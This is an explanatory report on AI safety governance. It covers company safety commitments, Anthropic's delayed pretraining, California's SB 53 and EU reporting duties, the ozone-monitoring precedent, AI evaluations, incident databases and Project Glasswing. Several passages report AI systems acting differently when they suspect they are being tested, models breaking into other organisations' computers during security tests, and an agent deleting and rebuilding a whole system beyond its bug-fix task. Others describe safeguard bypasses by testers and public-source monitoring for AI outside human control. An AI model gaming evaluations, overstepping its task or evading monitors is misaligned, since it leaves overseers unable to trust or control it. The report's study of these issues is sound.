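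Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counts a clause that lets a developer lower its safeguards to a rival's level as a relaxation of the developer's commitments. He also draws on experiments in which players had to contribute to a common fund to avoid a simulated climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know exactly where the disaster threshold lay, even among those who wanted it to succeed. AI companies whose thresholds are vague and differ from one another are in a similar position.

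Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file standard plans stating what would trigger action and what they would do. A company could deposit a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. An independent party would still have to decide whether the trigger had been met.

Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause with public safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outside experts review. It does not treat the goals as firm commitments, and it grades its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one goal, which was to build an internal system that could find ways around the company's biological-weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. The company declared the goal met on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early, after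 comparing the system with its outside programmes from April to September. Even when the company does the judging, a specific goal with a deadline and a comparison is much easier to judge than a promise to be careful.

### The delay of November 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still opposes a general halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but gave no test for deciding this. He also wanted companies to slow down, and described what Anthropic had done.

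Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company was moving technical staff to safety work and setting up computing systems to better protect its weights. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained one for research on more capable models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had caused the delay. He considered six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

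The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue during the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect, but even five times the estimate would be only about two weeks. He expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI was rapidly improving itself, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

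These figures come from a model of events that have not happened, and the group favours a far stricter pause. They also measure only one possible benefit. Amodei said the aim was to gain time to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of work on protecting weights could be useful even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost on schedule.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much changed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or would see training begin. Anthropic had already told investors in October, before its shares went on sale, that it had put off pretraining by more than a month. Since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the author believes that something did change. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one batch of models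 and was using its computers for the next stage of work, and the announcement doesn't answer that question.

The paused releases are an if-then commitment in reverse, since Anthropic has already imposed the pause and must now decide when to lift it. It has said that its filters against misuse must improve first, but not which test they must pass. Outside evaluators now work inside the company and might be able to confirm such details. However, according to thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, their access has turned out narrower than the "employee-like" access that AI companies had promised.

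OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Such decisions show that companies will sometimes accept a commercial cost, but they leave the public depending on the judgement of a few executives. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not a complete solution, and wants laws that would let the government block unsafe models.

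### What the law requires

Some voluntary practices have already become law. A draft of California's expert study of frontier AI called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools", according to Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report*. After the governor vetoed his earlier bill, state senator Scott Wiener drew on the study for SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

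SB 53 places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Each must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, which safeguards it applies, how it secures its model weights, and how it manages risk from models it uses only internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The company must review its framework every year, and publish any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

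California requires a company to follow its own framework, but it does not choose the thresholds or order anyone to stop at them. The fine is up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. A company can also weaken its framework by publishing a new version, as long as it explains the change. The duty is still valuable because a company that quietly ignored its framework would now be breaking the law.

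Companies may put less into the document that legally binds them. Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53, and in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays the criticism that this framework is weaker than the company's own policy and contains nothing binding about models used internally. Anthropic says it uses separate documents where the law differs from its policy. Lawyers would advise any company to promise less where a broken promise brings a fine. An inspector should therefore treat the legal framework as the company's minimum and ask why it omits anything found in the voluntary policy.

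New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties to write, publish and follow a framework. It also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the most serious risks, and a code of practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign the code define tiers of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and state which safeguards each tier requires. They must also decide in advance how they will judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if it is. They send the full framework to the European AI Office and may publish a summary. Developers who don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. Since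 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who fail to meet them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European code also asks each company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The thresholds contain no dates, but the estimate gives officials some idea of how long they have to check the safeguards for the next tier.

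## Monitoring for early signs of harm

A threshold is useful only if somebody keeps measuring how close the technology is to it. Once foresight has identified a possible harm, monitoring can show whether it is happening and whether the conditions for it are building up. Monitoring can also ease fears, because officials need measurements to show that a danger has not appeared.

Leading indicators change before people get hurt, and lagging indicators change afterwards. On a road, traffic speed is a leading indicator and the number of deaths is a lagging one. For the risk that AI will help people make biological weapons, useful leading indicators would be how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory (capability), how easily users get past its safeguards (access), and how many ask about dangerous microbes (use). Casualties and financial losses would be lagging indicators.

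Lagging indicators are hard to dispute but can come decades late, as the cancers caused by asbestos did. Leading indicators leave time to act but can mislead. AI's success on the virology test, for example, poorly predicted how well beginners using AI would do in a laboratory.

### The ozone layer

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans from the 1930s, partly because these chemicals don't burn and react with almost nothing. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, worked out where the gas would end up. Nothing near the ground would destroy it, so it would drift up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light would break it apart and release chlorine, which would attack the ozone that shields life below from most of that light:

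Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>

ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>

A chlorine atom first takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule. It then passes that atom to a lone oxygen atom, which leaves the chlorine free to react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules this way.

Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, but scientists could test each step of the argument that CFCs would deplete it. Within a few years, instruments on balloons found both CFCs and chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs from most aerosol cans, which accounted for about half of American CFC use. Aerosols were the cheapest use to replace because manufacturers could switch to gases such as butane or to a simple pump. Refrigerators and foams continued to use CFCs.

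The case for further restrictions on CFCs then seemed to weaken, as the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of how much of the ozone layer continued production would eventually destroy, from about 16% in 1979 to 2–4% by 1984. In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above the Halley research station had fallen from about 300 Dobson units, the usual measure, to about 200. They could recognise the fall because the station had measured ozone since the 1950s.

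An American satellite that had been passing over Antarctica since late 1978 had recorded the same loss. But the software that processed its data flagged anything below 180 units as a probable error, because nobody had ever seen such low values. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026), the lowest reading was 194 units in 1979, 173 in 1982 and 154 in 1983, so the software began to set aside the worst readings just as the hole deepened. NASA's scientists later said that they noticed the flagged values in 1984 and compared them with readings from a station at the South Pole. The station's instrument showed normal ozone because it had been set up incorrectly. The satellite team had kept the original data, so once the British paper appeared, the team could map a hole the size of a continent.

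Nobody had predicted the Antarctic ozone hole. Molina and Rowland had expected ozone to thin gradually around the world, and chemists did not suggest until 1986 that icy clouds in the polar winter were speeding up its destruction. Scientists used research aircraft to test that idea over Antarctica in August and September 1987. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September, two weeks before the flight team announced results that pointed firmly to chlorine as the cause.

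The first version of the treaty required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. It also required governments to review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using assessments by expert panels. They could vote to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covered, without ratifying a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries to 1996.

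DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, made a much vaguer promise in 1975. It advertised that it would stop production if "reputable evidence" showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone, but did not define such evidence. In early March 1988, DuPont was still telling senators that the evidence did not justify stopping. It announced a phase-out later that month, days after an international panel reported that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere too.

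A government in 1974 that prepared only for technologies that might escape control would have ignored CFCs. Companies could have closed their factories at any time, and nobody meant to damage the ozone layer. The gas already in the air could not be recovered, but it could not multiply either, so the amount began to fall once production ended.

According to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency, WMO, the 2022 scientific assessment projected that if policies stayed the same, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that in November 2026 American government scientists expected the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according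 to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to whether the ozone layer is recovering. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, and the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because unusually strong polar winds kept the air cold. The amount of ozone-depleting chemicals in the air is a steadier measure. WMO reports that it has fallen over Antarctica by about a third since 2000, relative to its level before the hole appeared. Ultraviolet light at ground level is more closely tied to the harm but harder to interpret. It has risen by up to 20% in Europe since 1995, and *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando* (2026), a Portuguese-language article on the ozone record, attributes 80% of the rise to thinner cloud cover.

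Monitoring has also exposed cheating and mistaken assumptions. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising again. Instruments in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that the treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products on the assumption that only 0.5% of them would leak. Together with space debris, rising leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

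### Testing what AI can do

AI has no equivalent of the Halley record, but governments have begun to build one. The British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023, and according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it has studied more than 30 of the most advanced systems. Its staff test abilities such as hacking computers and answering questions about dangerous chemistry and biology. They also try to break the safeguards, to measure how easily users could get access to these abilities. The time they needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. According to the UK government, they could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested in some way.

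Independent evaluators do similar work. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and estimates the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. Because it uses the same measure for old and new models, it can show a trend, and the doubling time of about seven months comes from that trend.

Such tests can become too easy to measure what models can do. If the longest task in a set takes a person eight hours, evaluators can't use the set to tell a model that can handle a day's work from one that can handle a month's. Longer tasks cost more to write and run, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that computing costs are putting financial pressure on evaluators just as models become harder to measure. Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,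 during a safety test.

Models also increasingly suspect that someone is testing them. On 2 December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI are weakening. When the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Anthropic's own audit found that this suspicion affected a real choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company hardly estimated whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse.

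OpenAI researchers compared how often six models heeded warnings in a test and in real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six heeded warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57–84% of test runs and 5–24% of real ones. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded 23% of the time, presumably because it treated the warning as a trick.

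The test cases matched real ones only approximately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. Such a test can therefore help rank models, but it is a poor way to estimate how often a model will misbehave outside the laboratory.

### Counting incidents

Incident databases record what has already gone wrong. The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index. The OECD's monitor, which searches the news automatically, found 435 incidents in January 2026, according to AI News. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the monitor has recently averaged more than 300 a month.

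One database counted fewer incidents in a year than the other found in a month, so neither can be measuring total harm. A 55% rise could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists have become more interested in it. Like the early counts of swine flu deaths, these counts lack a reliable denominator. The totals also mix very different events. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) gives as examples a fake video of the Ukrainian president surrendering and American prisons using AI to monitor inmates' calls. It also warns that the database's editors keep revising the figures for past years.

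The databases omit harms that nobody reports, including frauds whose victims never learn that AI was involved. They also omit most near misses, which would be the best early warning. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) treats media counts as an early sign of what is attracting public attention and an incomplete measure of harm. That seems right, so a government needs reports from the companies themselves.

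### Duties to report

California's SB 53 has required such reports since January 2026. A developer that has trained a model above the law's computing threshold must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice adds specific deadlines for companies that sign it:

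| Rules | What happened | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | European AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
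| EU code | A serious security breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days | The same |
| EU code | A death | 10 days | The same |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same |

Under the EU code, companies must also send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. In California, the largest developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. From 2027, the office will publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents.

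Most of these duties rely on lagging indicators, because they apply only after someone has been harmed. California's law, for example, does not require developers to report a break-in that injures nobody. The one notable exception is that developers must report a model that deceives them to evade their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

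Reporting duties also depend on companies noticing what happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models got into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. One took place in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, while gathering records to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, which no outsider could have done, and found no other case as serious. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so a seven-month delay in discovering a reportable incident would not breach it.

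Most governments have less information about early signs of harm from AI than California or the EU has. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Monitoring from public sources

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and human rights investigation. They propose an international body that would look for AI systems operating outside human control, without waiting for companies to report them. It would use open-source intelligence, which means drawing conclusions from public information, as the International Atomic Energy Agency already does to supplement its nuclear inspections.

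Bollinger and colleagues would start with the conversations with AI systems that people post online. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already collected hundreds of real incidents this way. They would also look for AI agents that make unexpected connections to other computers, and for agents whose explanations don't match their actions. One sign the interviewees trusted was an agent doing far more than its task required. In December 2025, for example, an Amazon coding agent that was supposed to fix a routine bug decided to delete and rebuild the whole system, causing a 13-hour outage.

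Other signs are easier to fake. Investigators noticed one agent because its account on a code-sharing site was active for 56 hours straight, but an operator could tell the next agent to be active only during working hours. People can also be mistaken for agents. One social network advertised itself as being only for AI agents, but later analysis suggested that people ran or directed many of the accounts.

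Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that public sources would miss the most revealing evidence, which is in cloud companies' logs, billing records and network data. These companies have little reason to share it. The researchers are inconsistent about one of their favourite signals, the traffic between AI agents and the few cloud providers that run the most capable models. They write that outsiders could monitor this traffic without special access, but also that the providers are the ones who can see it. The second statement is more plausible. Nobody has tested the methods against a confirmed loss of control, because there has not been one.

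They also warn that the monitoring body could create risks. Its files would attract spies, and perhaps AI systems trying to avoid detection. Publishing its methods in detail would show people how to evade them, but keeping them secret would exclude the volunteers it relies on. They suggest publishing the general approach and sharing the details only with trusted specialists.

Funding is another difficulty. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that the body would need about $50 million over its first two to three years, and they want most of it to come from philanthropists so that AI companies can't influence the findings. But a few wealthy donors, most of them American or British, would then shape what the body looked for, so they recommend a cap on each donor's share. They add that the body would have to keep showing its value to stay funded, so outside reviewers should check how many of its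 warnings turn out to be wrong.

### What makes an indicator usable

A usable indicator has a baseline, which is a record of what is normal. It also has a named person or body that must read it, and a decision that depends on the result. The ozone measurements eventually had all three, but most AI indicators do not:

| Indicator | Baseline | Who must read it | Decision tied to it |
|---|---|---|---|
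| Antarctic ozone | Measurements since the 1950s | The treaty's scientific panel | Governments review the controls at least every four years |
| Recorded AI incidents | Weak, because the counts depend on the method and on news coverage | Nobody in particular | None |
| British tests of AI models | Results for earlier models | The institute, which informs ministers and companies | None fixed in advance |
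| Incident reports under SB 53 | None yet | California's Office of Emergency Services | None fixed in advance |

The British institute's trends report deliberately makes no policy recommendations. This helps keep its results credible, but another official then has to decide how to respond to them. Xavier suggests that public bodies set "if-then" triggers in advance and review incidents, near misses and changes in AI capability every three or six months. Bollinger and colleagues want organisations to record an AI agent's normal behaviour from the day they start using it, since otherwise nobody can tell when that behaviour has drifted.

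A government could repeat the Active Site trial every year and compare each result with the first, in which 4 of the 77 beginners with AI completed the three main tasks. The results could go to the official responsible for biological security. Companies selling synthetic DNA might have to screen every order once 25% of the AI group succeeds while the group without AI stays near 5%.

In a group of 77, a success rate of 25% means about 19 people, too many to mistake for chance. But the forecasters expected a rate of only 7% in a 2026 repeat, or about five people instead of four. A trial of that size could not detect such a small change, so the government would have to recruit many more participants or accept that it would notice only a large jump. The rule should also state what happens if the rate stays near 5% for several years. For example, it could allow companies to loosen the filters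 that block honest biologists.

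## Restricting a technology or making society resilient to it

When monitoring shows that a dangerous capability is close, a government can try to stop it from spreading or to make its spread less damaging. If the capability is a program that finds flaws in software, the government can limit who may use it or help people repair the flaws before attackers find them. It can do both, but staff and money are limited, and people who study AI disagree about which approach deserves more of them.

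### Anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted anticipation with resilience. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers, while resilience means being able to cope with dangers once they appear and recover from them. The terms can be confusing because David Guston's "anticipatory governance" builds a general ability to manage surprises, so it has much in common with Wildavsky's resilience.

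Wildavsky thought anticipation works well when people know which danger is coming and what to do about it, as with measles. When they know neither, they are likely to spend money on the wrong danger and have less left for the one that arrives. He also argued that societies become safer largely through trial and error, so a rule that forbids any trial without proof of safety stops people from learning.

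Like Collingridge's advice, this argument assumes that a society can correct its errors, which it could not do with mirror bacteria. Resilience is therefore most attractive when the possible harms are varied and repairable.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for making society resilient to AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that anyone could estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which changed the world. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies.

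Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, because companies have to build products around a new method and then reorganise their work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, and think drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology like electricity.

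Slow adoption offers little protection against criminals, who can use a technology without reorganising a factory around it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how defenders respond.

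Computer security is Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of resilience. When the internet let malicious programs spread by themselves, teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and repairing it faster. Some of the testing tools were free for anyone to download and could find flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful and that government help might have reduced the damage.

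Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it has three features. It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but have not demonstrated. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency order. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. The definition is useful because it places measures on a scale. Kapoor and Narayanan regard voluntary testing before release as mild, for instance, and licences for AI models as far more intrusive.

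Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. These controls were at least partly enforceable because the materials for a bomb are hard to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, since the main techniques are widely known and rivals can match the best models within months. To keep dangerous models out of circulation, a government would have to control which models companies could publish, and perhaps what research could be published. It would also have to extend those controls to each new technology with similar uses.

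This is a strong argument against relying on restriction permanently, but a weaker one against a restriction that lasts a few months. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that early testing could give defenders time to prepare. The comparison also slightly understates what governments can control, because training the most capable models still takes large numbers of advanced chips. But developers can copy a finished model to another country, which they can't do with uranium.

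By November 2026 the argument for resilience depended less on AI improving slowly. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announces a new research organisation and places its outlook between two others. Some people expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, while others want technology to fit existing institutions. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, but they also expect human institutions to limit the pace of change. They call resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risk.

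### Avoiding, defending and remedying

"Resilience" can be a vague aim. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, make it more precise by following a harm from the creation of an AI capability to its final damage, and asking where people could interrupt it. They illustrate this with spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a fake message tailored to a particular person. In their example, the target is an arms manufacturer:

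| Stage | What happens | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a model that can write convincing messages | Train it to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | The criminal gets access to the model | Close the accounts of people who misuse it |
| Use | The criminal sends messages to the manufacturer's staff | **Avoid:** make staff names and contact details harder to find |
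| Initial harm | An employee believes a message, and the criminal gets into the files | **Defend:** train staff, flag suspicious messages, require a colleague's approval to open secret files |
| Impact | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon | **Remedy:** plant false documents among the real ones |

The measures in the first two rows restrict the technology, and those in the other three adapt society to it. Bernardi and colleagues compare this distinction to the one in climate policy between cutting emissions and adapting to the warming that happens anyway.

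The effects of the measures multiply. Suppose criminals would otherwise launch 100 such attacks a year, one in ten would succeed, and each success would cost $5 million, for an average loss of $50 million a year. If avoidance reduces the attacks to 60, defence reduces the success rate to 4%, and remedies reduce the cost of each success to $3 million, the loss falls by about 86%, to $7.2 million, although no single measure would cut it by more than 60%. The reduction would be smaller if one weakness defeated several measures at once, for example if an employee sold the criminals a password and a list of the false documents.

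Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement restriction because they expect restriction to become harder. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered to train a model of the same quality for a tenth of that. As costs fall, a government would have to supervise smaller and smaller developers, and eventually individuals. Restrictions also block useful work, since a filter that stops a terrorist from asking about viruses may stop a medical student too.

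The scheme fits some dangers better than others. Bernardi and colleagues also apply it to passive loss of control, and suggest that public agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles. That works only while the agencies can still overrule the AI systems, so nearly all the protection against the strictest form of loss of control has to come before it happens.

### The case for restriction

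The journalist Derek Thompson admires the normal-technology essay but doubts its conclusions about safety. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he argues that AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because its dangers emerge unexpectedly, and even its developers don't know what they will be. He concludes that this could justify preventing companies from selling products that are too dangerous. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson worries partly about AI that improves itself. He notes that cars changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses.

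Other critics expect even faster progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and that the results will make present judgements about its limits irrelevant. If so, a defence that takes five years to build might be obsolete before it is finished.

But unknown dangers also make restriction difficult, because legislators can't prohibit what nobody has thought of. They can only take broad measures, such as requiring tests of every powerful model before its release. Wildavsky recommended resilience for this kind of uncertainty. Thompson's argument therefore needs the further premise that some unknown harms could be too large or too sudden for society to recover from.

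That premise is most plausible in biology. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that biological attacks take less time and money to prepare than the defences against them. It also argues that AI helps attackers more, because they mainly lack knowledge, which a model can supply, whereas defenders need factories, stockpiles and detection equipment. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that attackers also need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and that governments can intervene at each of those points. In the Active Site trial, beginners with AI did no better overall than those without it, which gives some support to their reply, though only for the models of mid-2025. But deaths in an epidemic can't be undone, so a temporary restriction is more valuable here while the slow defences are being built.

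### Claude Mythos Preview

Software was the first field in which a leading company held back a model largely to give defenders time. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later found the flaw in HAWK, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

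Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning. This supports Thompson's point that dangerous abilities can arise as a by-product of useful ones, though here Anthropic noticed them before release.

Project Glasswing gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before other developers produced similar models. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. In the terms of Bernardi and colleagues, the project both limited diffusion and helped defence.

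Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) distinguished the ability to find a weakness in a program from the ability to work out how to exploit it, for example to take over the computer. The public debate had mixed the two together.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them on exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some commentators had thought the two models were about equal because they compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

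The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had paid for extensive searching, and cheaper models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws came mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. That is still important because people have to check every report.

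### What the delay bought

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the April announcement. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the company blocked it from answering certain requests, including those about cybersecurity and biology, and passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. The same model without some of these safeguards is called Mythos 5. In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access with looser filters for security professionals who could prove they qualified.

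On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for such a release. Its change of position 18 days later makes more sense if it decided to divert whole categories of request, which is simpler than telling a defender's question from an attacker's. Diverting them probably reduced the danger, but it also took the best public tool away from ordinary defenders.

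By late May, about 50 of the partners had used the head start to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Large companies can make such repairs because they own their code and employ people to fix it.

Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, fared worse. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, some of whom asked it to slow down because they needed time to write fixes. By 22 May, the maintainers had fixed 75. More fixes were to be expected, because many of the reports were recent and a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average.

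The number of fixes was still low nearly five months after Glasswing's launch, when Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic reported 26,153 findings, but only 2,545 had reached a maintainer. The ledger listed 202 as fixed and the company's dashboard listed 421, or about 8% and 17% of those that had reached a maintainer. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but the figures are Anthropic's own. Among the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

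In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier calls the project a fantastic publicity move and complains that Anthropic expects outsiders to trust figures it won't explain. His complaint is only partly fair, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. It is fairer about the totals, which Anthropic could make consistent without revealing anything.

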